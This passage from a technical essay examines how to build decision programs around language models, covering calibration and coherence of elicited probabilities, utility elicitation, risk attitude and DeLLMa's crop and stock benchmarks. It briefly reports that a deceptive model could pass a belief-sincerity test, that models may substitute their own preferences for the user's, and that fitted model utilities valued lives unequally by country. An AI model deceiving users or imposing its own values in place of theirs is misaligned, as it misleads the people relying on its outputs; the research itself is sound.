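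| | Assuming independence | True, if they are linked |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Drought only | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Disruption only | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Both columns give a drought a probability of 0.3 and a disruption 0.2, so a calibration test on single factors could not detect the mistake. Suppose a farmer can survive either event alone but would lose 100 if both happened, and insurance against that loss costs 10. If the code assumes independence, it calculates an expected loss of 6 and declines the insurance. The true expected loss is 15, so the farmer should buy it.

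The assumption doesn't change the expected loss if the losses add up. If a drought causes a loss of 20 and a disruption a loss of 30, with no extra loss when they coincide, the expected loss is 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 12 in both columns. The assumption can cause errors when an outcome depends on a combination of events.

Revenue is price times yield, and *DeLLMa* treats a fruit's price and yield as separate factors. A poor harvest tends to raise the price. Suppose price and yield are each equally likely to be 20% above or 20% below normal. If they always move in opposite directions, revenue is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of normal every year. A program that assumes they are independent would overstate both the average and the risk, because it would calculate an average revenue of 1.00, with a one-in-four chance each of 0.64 and 1.44.

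The builder can account for dependence between factors by asking the model for conditional probabilities. If the model assigns 0.3 to a drought and 0.5 to a disruption given a drought, the code multiplies them to get 0.15 for both happening. Sixteen factors have too many combinations to ask about each one, but the builder can condition only on one or two factors that influence the rest. If each factor has three possible values and the other 15 depend only on the climate, the program needs 3 + 15 × 9 = 138 scores, compared with 48 under independence. This works only if the model's conditional probabilities are accurate and consistent with its other answers.

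### How well calibrated current models are

Questions about future events give the cleanest evidence, because their answers cannot be in the training data. On ForecastBench, a benchmark of such questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported a Brier score of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20 a year later. It projected that models would match superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, in November 2026. They may have done so by July 2026, when the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems did not differ significantly from the superforecasters'.

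Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 while the AI systems keep improving. The institute acknowledges this and says its statistical method for comparing the two becomes less reliable as time passes. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the forecasters with a tougher standard, the market price that ForecastBench shows them on questions from prediction markets. By August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters had scored worse than that price and none had reliably beaten it. A builder should probably use the market price for any state that has one.

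These scores are for whole systems. The top one, from the company Cassi AI, writes sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A wrapper that sends a single prompt probably won't match its score. The Brier score depends on resolution as well as reliability, so it does not show whether events given a 10% probability happen 10% of the time.

Direct checks of calibration give mixed results. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged the match forecasts of seven model versions and found that the probabilities broadly matched how often the outcomes occurred, with no consistent bias. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four frontier agents over 104 matches. The agents made similar predictions but differed sharply in calibration, so a builder cannot assume that two models with similar forecasts give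 equally reliable probabilities at the decision threshold.

When a model's probabilities are biased, they are usually overconfident. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined a small model built for forecasting. Its probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5, but answers it gave 0.93 were right only 70% of the time, and answers it gave 0.75 only 44%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that frontier models' probabilities on prediction markets exceed the observed frequencies, and that versions with more reasoning have higher calibration error. By contrast, *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, found that more reasoning generally improved calibration. It also found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better. The effect of reasoning seems to depend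 on the task, so a builder has to measure it.

Models give their worst probabilities when estimating their own chance of success, as an agent must when it decides whether to attempt a task or pass it on. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had a frontier model estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The estimates averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. The ranking was still informative, since the model solved two of the 42 problems to which it gave 0.50–0.59 and three of the eight to which it gave 0.80–0.89.

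On questions that require searching through documents, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident in its answers but right only about 82% of the time. Its errors were therefore about nine times as common as its stated confidence implied. A program that sends answers to a human reviewer when the risk of error exceeds 10% would have accepted nearly all of these answers without review. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried among other material.

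### Whether the probabilities fit together

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. Suppose a model gives a batch a 0.15 chance of being defective and, in another call, a 0.95 chance of being sound. The code could take the chance of a defect to be 0.15 or 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and these two values fall on opposite sides of the firm's threshold.

Research on whether language models give coherent probabilities starts with *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* by Zhu and Griffiths, which first appeared in 2024. According to *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), Zhu and Griffiths found that models broke simple rules of probability in the same patterns as people. One such rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1. Another is that two events together cannot be more likely than either alone.

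Newer models break the second rule much less often. On 50 English items, *OptimismBench* (2026) recorded violation rates of 0% for Gemini Flash 3, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 5% for Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. But on items where the probability should rise or fall steadily with a dose, each of the five models got the order wrong 28–33% of the time. Such errors would make a wrapper less reliable when it compares several strengths of the same action.

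How a program reads the probability also affects consistency. A program with access to the model's internals can use the probability the model assigns to "yes" as the first word of its answer, instead of the stated number. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far the probabilities of an event and its opposite were from summing to 1. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the average gap was 0.293 with first-word probabilities and 0.122 with stated numbers. For Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly, it was 0.064. But when Jev was asked separately about three states that covered every possibility, its probabilities summed to 0.14 more than 1.

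Potash set current models a harder test, which has to do with the conditional questions above. By the law of total probability,

P(X) = sum over z of P(z) × P(X given z)

In the earlier example, 20% of the machines are worn and have accidents with probability 0.80 without service, while the rest have them with probability 0.05, so the overall probability of an accident without service is 0.20. A model that accepts those figures but answers 0.12 when asked for the overall probability directly is incoherent. Potash gave seven models short records, such as an inspection log with the symptom rates of three faults, and asked for each part of the formula in a separate call. Every question had an exact right answer. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, which made it possible to separate noise from persistent incoherence.

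The results are in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent part | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
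| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The persistent part is a root mean square, so a few large gaps can push it above the average gap, as they did for DeepSeek. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same average gap, but GLM's comes mostly from noise, which averaging repeated answers would reduce, while most of Gemini's remains however often the program asks.

The two best models are within about two percentage points of perfect coherence on average, a large change from what Zhu and Griffiths described. All seven models were nearly coherent when the synthetic records gave every figure. They also handled questions about imposing a treatment when they had a table of counts, which is encouraging because a wrapper needs answers to causal questions. Coherence was worse with verbal evidence about claims that have several linked parts, where the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash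 and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. In an earlier test on medical cases, Yamin and colleagues found much larger inconsistencies in language models than in a statistical model trained on the data.

A model's probabilities can be coherent but inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed from the true probabilities by about four times as much as they differed from each other. If the true probability is 0.10, an error of 0.34 in log-odds gives an answer of about 0.07 or 0.135.

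A builder can still use incoherence as a warning sign, since checking for it requires no record of outcomes. Potash found that, within every model, answers with a gap above 0.5 were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with a gap of 0.1 or less. Part of this difference is automatic, because two answers that disagree cannot both be right. The check does not show which answer is wrong. When Gemini's answers conflicted, the sum over cases was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the direct answer was better on average. Since breaking a question into conditional parts can make a forecast worse, the builder should try both methods on cases with known answers.

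### What the stated number leaves out

A wrapper's code receives only the probability the model reports. If the model picked up information from the case that this number does not reflect, the code cannot use it. Yamin and colleagues designed a test for such missing information that requires no access to the model's internals and no assumption about what the model values.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. In a separate conversation, the model diagnoses 40 of the 100 as ill. If the probabilities reflected all the relevant information, the disease would be equally common in both groups, with about 12 cases among the 40 diagnosed as ill and 18 among the other 60. If there are instead 20 cases among the 40 and 10 among the 60, the diagnoses contain information that is missing from the probabilities.

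Formally, the action should be independent of the true state once the stated probability is known. Yamin and colleagues prove that this holds for anyone whose choices depend on the case only through their belief, even if they choose somewhat randomly or weigh losses more heavily than gains. Their second condition is that higher stated probabilities should shift choices toward the actions that are better if the patient is ill. A model that meets both conditions behaves like some roughly rational decision maker who believes the stated numbers. Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated deceiver could also meet both conditions, so meeting them does not prove that the numbers are sincere.

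The test covered four diagnoses. The cases of structural heart disease and diabetes came from real patient data, and those of fever and colic in children came from probability models built by a pediatric expert. The language models tested were GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. Each saw 200 cases per diagnosis, each case five times, and could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

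All 16 combinations of model and diagnosis failed the independence test. To measure the size of the failure, Yamin and colleagues trained one statistical model to predict the disease from the stated probability, and another to predict it from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced the squared error by these amounts, averaged over the four diagnoses:

| Model | Reduction in error | 95% interval |
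|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

The loss was largest for heart disease, at 16% across models, and smallest for fever, at 2%. The results fit the second condition better. Choices moved clearly in the right direction in nine of the 16 combinations, and only Llama-4 Scout on fever clearly violated the condition. Recalibration did not restore independence, because it can stretch, compress or merge the stated numbers but cannot add information to them.

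This result should be read with care because the proof assumes that the value of an action depends only on the action and the disease. Suppose a model was more willing to diagnose older patients because a missed diagnosis harms them more. It would fail the test even if the probabilities it gave were complete, because age also predicts disease. Yamin and colleagues reply that outputs alone cannot distinguish such preferences from beliefs, so they count both as beliefs.

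The other reason is noise. The model gave the number and chose the action in separate conversations, and repeated answers varied by about 0.1. Even if both reflected the same belief, the action would be a second noisy measurement of it and would improve the prediction. If noise explains much of the gap, averaging several answers would recover most of the information a single number omits.

Smolin and Wilder allow for noise from the start. They assume that each case has one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that all 16 of its answers are noisy readings of it. The answers were one stated probability, two choices from five-point scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions. The stated probability varies around z, and for each decision j,

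logit P(yes) = α_j + β_j × logit(z)

where logit is the log-odds and β_j is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They fitted α and β on one set of cases, then used some of a model's answers on new cases to infer z and predict the rest.

For the most capable of the nine models, the method correctly predicted which of two cases would get the higher answer 80–95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number or using more flexible curves did not improve the predictions. For weaker models, the relationship was in the expected direction but much noisier.

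They then inferred z from the stated probability alone. For the best models, that single answer provided over 90% of the above-chance predictive power that all the other answers provided together. So a wrapper can get most of a strong model's belief from one question, but with a weak model it gets a poor summary of a belief that is already less consistent. They also repeated a version of the independence test using z. For highly capable models, the decisions added little information about the outcome beyond z, less than 5% in relative terms. This fits the noise explanation, though the test is easier to pass because z is partly inferred from the decisions.

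A model's internal activations may contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested this on the small forecasting model described earlier by training a simple readout of the activations to predict whether an answer was right. The readout's calibration error was 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated probabilities, but it was no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On those questions, the stated probabilities were on the wrong scale but had not lost any information that the readout could find. On questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, which differed from the training data, the stated probabilities ranked answers barely better than chance.

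## Asking the model for utilities and computing the choice

Besides probabilities, the code needs a utility for every combination of option and state. It can compute the utilities from a formula, take them from the user or ask the language model for them.

### When not to ask

If the goal has a known formula, such as price times yield in *DeLLMa*'s farming problems, the code should compute the utility itself. To choose between crops, it can ask the model for the percentage changes in price and yield, then multiply. If a fruit sells for $1,000 a ton and yields 10 tons an acre, a 10% rise in price and a 5% fall in yield give revenue of $1,100 × 9.5 = $10,450 an acre. Liu and colleagues wanted a general method, so *DeLLMa* has the model rank outcomes instead.

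The same applies to costs that somebody already knows. In the recall case, the firm's accountants can estimate the cost better than a model that has never seen the accounts. Asking the model makes sense when there are too many outcomes for a person to rate and no formula covers the ways they differ, as with apartments that vary in size, light and commute.

### Ratings, rankings and gambles

The simplest prompt asks for a rating, such as a number from 0 to 100. This takes one call per outcome, but an outcome rated 80 may not be twice as far above the worst outcome as one rated 40. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, recommend money as the unit because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, at least for sums small enough that utility is proportional to money.

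However, dollar ratings from language models are not fully consistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a user's tastes to six models and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms in two ways. They asked for the most the user would pay for an item. They also showed the models two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. If a user would pay $300 for one flight and $360 for another, the answer to the second question should also imply a $60 difference in value.

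Ford and colleagues repeated each question 15 times to average out noise, then fitted a single set of dollar values to all the answers. The typical remaining error was 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19–45% for hotels. The two kinds of question gave significantly different answers in 42–88% of comparisons, depending on the model. The answers clearly favored opposite items in only one of 48 comparisons for GPT-5.5 and six of 48 for Claude Opus 4.8. A builder who only needs to know which of two items is better can therefore mostly rely on either question, but expected utility also depends on how much better it is. The experiment doesn't show which question comes closer to what a real user wants, and Ford and colleagues advise checking the model's answers against human judgments.

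The model can rank outcomes or pick the better of two without giving numbers. This is easier, and people can check the result. But a forced choice can produce a preference where there is none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models also answer "equal preference" or "depends", and the models did so in 48–100% of questions about their preferences.

Asking the model about gambles takes the most calls, but it measures the utilities the formula needs. In the version of the recall problem where a recall costs 1 whether or not the batch is defective and a missed defect costs 10, the three outcomes are selling a sound batch, recalling, and missing a defect. The program gives the first, which is the best, a utility of 1 and the last, which is the worst, a utility of 0. It then asks the model whether the firm should recall the batch or sell it if the probability of a defect were 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and so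 on. Economists call such a series a price list. If the answers switch to recalling at 10%, recalling is as good as a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst, so its utility is 0.9.

Answers near the switching point are the least reliable. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models tend to pick by position when two options are nearly identical, so the program should ask each question with the options in both orders. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines 15 kinds of choice task because no single kind reveals every aspect of a model's preferences. Its statistical model also allows for random errors. For a single utility, one price list with repeated questions is usually enough.

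### How *DeLLMa* gets from rankings to a choice

*DeLLMa* uses rankings. With four fruits and the settings from the main farming experiments, the procedure is:

1. The code samples 64 states from the forecast probabilities and pairs each one with every fruit, which gives 256 state-option pairs. One pair might be "plant avocados; continued drought, avocado price up, yield down".
2. It shuffles the pairs and divides them into batches of 32, each of which shares a quarter of its pairs with the batch before.
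3. The model ranks each batch by how well the pairs serve the user's goal.
4. The code converts each ranking into pairwise preferences. A ranking of 32 gives 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 of them. In another version, the code records only that the top pair beat the other 31.
5. The code fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the preferences, which gives every state-option pair a score.
6. It averages each fruit's 64 scores and picks the fruit with the highest average.

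The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns wins and losses into scores. If outcomes i and j have scores s_i and s_j, then

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_j − s_i))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The fit finds the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Without the overlap in step 2, the batches would share no pairs, and the code could not compare the winner of one batch with the winner of another.

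Step 6 replaces the sum over all states with a Monte Carlo estimate, which is an average over random samples:

EU(a) ≈ (1/n) × sum over the n sampled states of U(state, a)

No probability appears in this formula because likely states turn up more often in the sample. Every fruit faces the same 64 states, so no fruit can win because it happened to draw better weather. If σ_a and σ_b are the standard deviations of two options' utilities across states and ρ is their correlation, then

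variance of the estimated difference = (σ_a² + σ_b² − 2ρσ_aσ_b) / n

If the two options' utilities each have a standard deviation of 10 and their correlation is 0.8, the estimated difference in expected utility has a standard error of 0.8 when both options are scored on the same 64 states and 1.8 when each is scored on its own sample of 64. Sharing states reduces the error as long as the same states tend to be good for both options.

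Sampling is risky when a rare state matters. A state with probability 0.02, like the contamination in the recall case, has a 27% chance (0.98^64) of not appearing in 64 samples, in which case the code chooses as if it were impossible. If there are few enough states, the code should use the exact sum. Otherwise, the builder can leave known disasters out of the sampling and add them back weighted by their probabilities.

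Liu and colleagues tested the models' rankings against human judgments. Annotators saw two state-option pairs in random order and marked which was better or that they were uncertain. They agreed with GPT-4's rankings on 70.4% of comparisons, with Gemini 1.5's on 69.6% and with Claude 3's on 65.3%. Two annotators agreed with each other on 77.5%, and Liu and colleagues describe the models' agreement with humans as on par with this.

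This is weak support because the annotators were the authors, random guessing would match a two-way choice half the time, and the models fell 7 to 12 points short of the human figure. For the farming problems, revenue would have been a better standard than the annotators' opinions, at least where the listed changes in price and yield determine which outcome brings in more. The study also checked only which outcome was better, not by how much.

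### Why a ranking is not enough

Suppose a batch has a 50% chance of being defective. Selling it is then a 50/50 gamble between the best outcome, a sound sale with utility 1, and the worst, a missed defect with utility 0, so the expected utility of selling is 0.5. The code should sell if recalling has a utility of 0.45 but recall if it has a utility of 0.60, even though recalling ranks second among the three outcomes in both cases.

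Expected utility therefore needs what John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined in the 1940s, a utility function that ranks gambles correctly by their averages. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists the four conditions under which someone's preferences have such a function:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: the preferences contain no cycles.
- Continuity: some mixture of a better and a worse outcome is exactly as good as one in between.
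- Independence: parts that two gambles have in common do not affect which is better.

Only the zero point and unit of such a function are arbitrary, so u and 3u + 5 always lead to the same choice. A ranking of guaranteed outcomes determines much less, because any numbers in the right order represent it equally well.

The gap between two Bradley-Terry scores measures how consistently one outcome is preferred to the other, not how much better it is, even though the scores look like utilities. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of two improvements to a chatbot's answer, one that corrects a spelling error and one that removes dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements about the same value. They also prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always find the best of several chatbots when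 each does better on different questions.

To fix this, they collected over 25,000 human judgments of how much money each improvement was worth. Scores trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than scores trained on comparisons alone. The test favors scores trained on the same kind of data, but it shows that people's amounts contain information about size that their choices leave out.

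In *DeLLMa*, the gaps between scores depend even less on value, because the model rarely compares the same two outcomes more than once. The gaps depend mostly on how many other sampled outcomes rank between the two and how often batches conflict. If the rankings never conflict, wider gaps always fit better, and the scores grow without limit unless the program penalizes large ones. If three outcomes are ranked in a consistent order and the penalty treats all scores alike, the middle outcome's score is exactly halfway between the other two.

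Setting the utility of recalling to 0.5 instead of the correct 0.9 would be a serious mistake. The code recalls a batch when this utility exceeds 1 − p, where p is the probability of a defect, so the mistake raises the threshold for p from 0.1 to 0.5. A batch with a 0.3 chance of being defective would then stay on sale, even if that probability is perfectly calibrated.

With many samples, the scores behave roughly like positions in the ranking, and the code favors the option that most often ranks higher. Suppose one crop earns $100,000 in every state, while another earns $90,000 in 80% of states and $300,000 in the rest. The second earns more on average, at $132,000, but a Bradley-Terry fit to consistent rankings gives the first the higher average score because it earns more in most states. That is wrong for a farmer who wants to maximize expected revenue.

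### When the scores can serve as utilities

Sometimes the code needs only the order of the outcomes. If one option is at least as likely as another to reach each level of the ranking or higher, its expected utility is at least as high under any utilities that respect the order. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. The code can check for it before using the scores, and if one option dominates the rest, the code can choose it regardless of how the scores are spaced.

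Without dominance, using the scores as utilities assumes that a model's inconsistency depends only on the difference in utility, in the same way for every pair. Comparisons between close outcomes would then give mixed results and comparisons between distant ones would not, so we could infer the distance from how often each outcome is preferred. This requires repeated comparisons and an order that does not depend on the other outcomes in the batch. The second requirement is doubtful because *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that models broadly satisfied the other conditions it tested but did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding a third option should not change the preference between two others.

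The assumption is testable if the builder includes gambles among the outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran such a test on 23 models. They presented pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which the model would prefer, in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with its own variance σ²(x):

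P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Because each outcome has its own variance, inconsistent answers about one outcome need not mean that it is close in value to the others.

Some items were lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the fitted numbers are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, a lottery's fitted utility should equal the expected utility of its prizes. The gap shrank as models became more capable, including when the prompt did not state the probabilities. This is the best evidence that fitted scores from a strong model can approximate real utilities. But it is a trend across models, and a builder needs to know the size of the gap for a particular model and kind of outcome. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites other tests that found widespread violations of the four conditions, though fewer when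 models reasoned for longer.

If the scores fail the test, the builder can still use them to rank the outcomes and use gambles to find the spacing between utilities. The program uses price lists to find the utilities of five or six outcomes spread across the ranking, then interpolates the rest. *DeLLMa* chose better crops than the same models did when choosing directly, so its scores contain useful information even without this step.

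### Whose utilities they are

*Revealed Rationality* notes that a model can satisfy all four conditions and still have a terrible utility function. A wrapper should use the user's utilities, but a model prompted for them may return utilities closer to its own.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, measured how far models adopt a user's costs. They reused the diagnoses, models and actions (diagnose, rule out or defer) from their earlier medical study, again asking for the probability and the decision separately. They assumed that a false positive, a false negative and a deferral each had a fixed cost, and that

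P(action) = e^(−L(action)) / sum over all actions of e^(−L)

where L is the action's expected cost under the model's stated probability. They then found the cost ratios that best explained the decisions, such as how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm.

They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table gives the share of decisions that were optimal under these self-reported costs, under the costs fitted to the model's ordinary decisions, and under costs fitted again after the prompt stated the user's costs.

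| Model | Self-reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with the user's costs in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 58.0% | 74.6% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24.2% | 82.2% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 73.7% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 76.7% |

Fitted costs have a built-in advantage over self-reported ones because they are chosen to match the model's decisions. Even so, the self-reported costs did far worse for three of the four models, so asking a model for its trade-offs is not a reliable way to learn them.

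When the prompt stated the user's costs, the models' fitted ratios usually moved toward the stated ones, but by uneven amounts. Yamin and colleagues count a ratio as near the target if it covers 80–120% of the distance. GPT-5 at high effort was the most likely to land in that range, but it moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. At minimal effort it moved the wrong way in 25% and otherwise tended to stop short. DeepSeek-R1 moved the wrong way most often, and Llama-4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot.

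This made the instructions measurably less effective. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much each instruction would reduce losses if the model adopted the stated costs exactly and kept its beliefs. These predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reductions. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs the model seemed to have adopted instead, so imperfect adoption explained most of the shortfall. Adding the true probability of disease to the prompt also changed the fitted costs, and models became less willing to defer.

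The wording may explain part of the result, because the prompt measured deferral by asking whether the model could make a decision, and the answer depends on confidence as much as on how bad each outcome is. The models are also from 2025, and Smolin and Wilder found that the newer GPT-5.6 Terra came close to instructed thresholds. But a wrapper avoids the problem whenever the user can state how bad each outcome is, because the code applies a ratio of 9 to 1 exactly. The problem returns if the program asks the model to rank outcomes for the user, since that also instructs the model to adopt someone else's preferences.

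If the user's description leaves something out, the model's own preferences may fill the gap. Mazeika and colleagues found that these preferences were surprisingly orderly. In the largest models, they formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing; for example, GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

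To calculate that figure, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a × ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate (the number of lives in one that equals a life in the other) is e^((difference in b) / a). With a = 0.5, a difference in b of 1.15 gives an exchange rate of ten, and half that difference gives about three. Small shifts in the fitted utilities can therefore produce large changes in the exchange rate.

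Later studies disagree about what such utilities mean. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared two rating scales for the value of lives in different countries and found a hierarchy of countries when the scale had no neutral midpoint. On this view, the forced choice helped create the preference. Mazeika and colleagues' fit can represent indifference as an even split between the two answers, but it still converts a small, consistent tilt toward one answer into an exchange rate.

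Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote six variants of each, three with less of what made it attractive or unattractive and three with more. They compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes and counted how often the model's preference never fell as the versions improved. GPT-5.4 passed in 41% of cases without reasoning and 59% with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed in 54% and 74%. The test is strict, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. Still, a wrapper compares outcomes that differ by degrees, so it matters if a utility falls when the outcome improves.

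*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) confirmed that the fitted utilities are orderly but found that they did not motivate the models. In seven models, the utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. The researchers then told each model that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's essay, translation or other text won a competition. Texts written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat those written for a low-ranked one 51% of the time, no better than chance, whereas a direct request for more effort raised the win rate to 77%. This is evidence against treating the utilities as goals that drive a model's behavior in general. The result is less reassuring for a wrapper, because its code acts on the numbers whether or not they motivate the model.

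A builder can check whether the utilities reflect the model's own preferences instead of the user's by changing the description of the user. If the prompt first describes a tenant who hates commuting and then one who works from home, the utility the model assigns to a short commute should fall sharply. If it barely changes, the numbers probably come from the model's defaults.

### Choosing an attitude to risk

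*Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines risk preference as how much someone prefers a guaranteed outcome to a risky one with the same expected reward. In expected utility theory, the shape of the utility function determines risk preference. If utility is proportional to money, as in *DeLLMa*, where it is price times yield, the user is risk-neutral. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the user is risk-averse.

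Suppose a steady crop earns $100,000 for certain, while a risky one earns $250,000 or $10,000 with equal probability. The table shows the certain sum that is as good as the risky crop under each of three utility functions for revenue x.

| Utility | Equivalent certain sum | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| x | $130,000 | Risky crop |
| √x | $90,000 | Steady crop |
| ln x | $50,000 | Steady crop |

The probabilities and revenues are identical in each row, so better forecasts can't settle which crop is right. The builder, or preferably the farmer, has to choose an attitude to risk. If the program leaves this to the model, the choice is still made, but nobody can see it. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to a ranking also implies an attitude to risk, which nobody chose and which depends on the other outcomes in the sample.

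To choose the function, the program can ask the farmer what guaranteed amount would be as good as an even chance of $250,000 or $10,000. An answer near $90,000 fits the square root, and a second gamble with different amounts tests whether the same function fits that answer too. The builder also has to decide what x includes. A farmer with $500,000 in savings and a logarithmic utility for total wealth would value the risky crop at about $118,000 and should plant it, but applying the same function to revenue alone would lead the program to reject it.

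A firm that makes hundreds of small, unrelated decisions a year can usually be risk-neutral about each one, because gains and losses even out, but a firm that could go bankrupt over a single contaminated batch should be risk-averse.

Whatever attitude the builder chooses belongs in the utilities. If the builder also tells the model to err on the high side when it estimates the probability of a defect, the code counts the same caution twice. For example, if the true probability is 0.06 and the model reports 0.12 to be safe, the code recalls the batch, even though the threshold of 0.1 already reflects how much worse a missed defect is than a needless recall.

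## How wrappers perform against the model's own decisions

Liu and colleagues ran the best-known test of a wrapper against the model inside it. Their program, *DeLLMa*, used GPT-4 and picked the best option far more often than GPT-4 or a newer reasoning model did when asked directly. But the problems were less varied than one might expect from their number, and the forecasts contributed little to the gain.

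### *DeLLMa*'s results on crops and stocks

In the farming problems, a Californian farmer picks one fruit to plant on ten acres. The prompt summarizes a September 2021 US Department of Agriculture report and gives each fruit's current price and yield. The right answer is the fruit with the highest price times yield in the following year. In the stock problems, a trader sees 24 months of prices, buys one stock on December 1, 2023 and sells it on December 29. The right answer is the stock with the highest return. There are 120 problems of each kind, and each problem has two to seven options.

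Liu and colleagues compared *DeLLMa* with three ways of getting a decision from GPT-4: a direct question, a majority vote over repeated answers, and a chain of three prompts, first for the unknown factors, then for their likelihood, then for a choice. They also put the direct question to o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024. They show the GPT-4 baseline results only in graphs, but *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives numbers for the same problems.

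| Method | Farming | Stocks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct question | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4, majority vote | 27.5% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4, chain of prompts | 38.3% | 23.3% |
| o1-preview, direct question | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| *DeLLMa* with GPT-4, best settings | 73.3% | 64.2% |

Random guessing would average 30.4%, so most baselines did about as well as guessing or worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models echoing the tone of the text without working through what might change. For example, GPT-4 wrongly chose grapefruit over apples because it assumed that a high price caused by the previous year's extreme weather would last.

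### One ranking behind 120 problems

The 120 farming problems are all the sets of two or more fruits from the same seven (2^7 − 7 − 1 = 120), and all concern the same year, so a single ranking of the seven fruits by revenue determines every right answer. The best fruit is the right answer in all 63 sets that contain it, the second-best in 31, the third in 15, and the other four in a total of 11.

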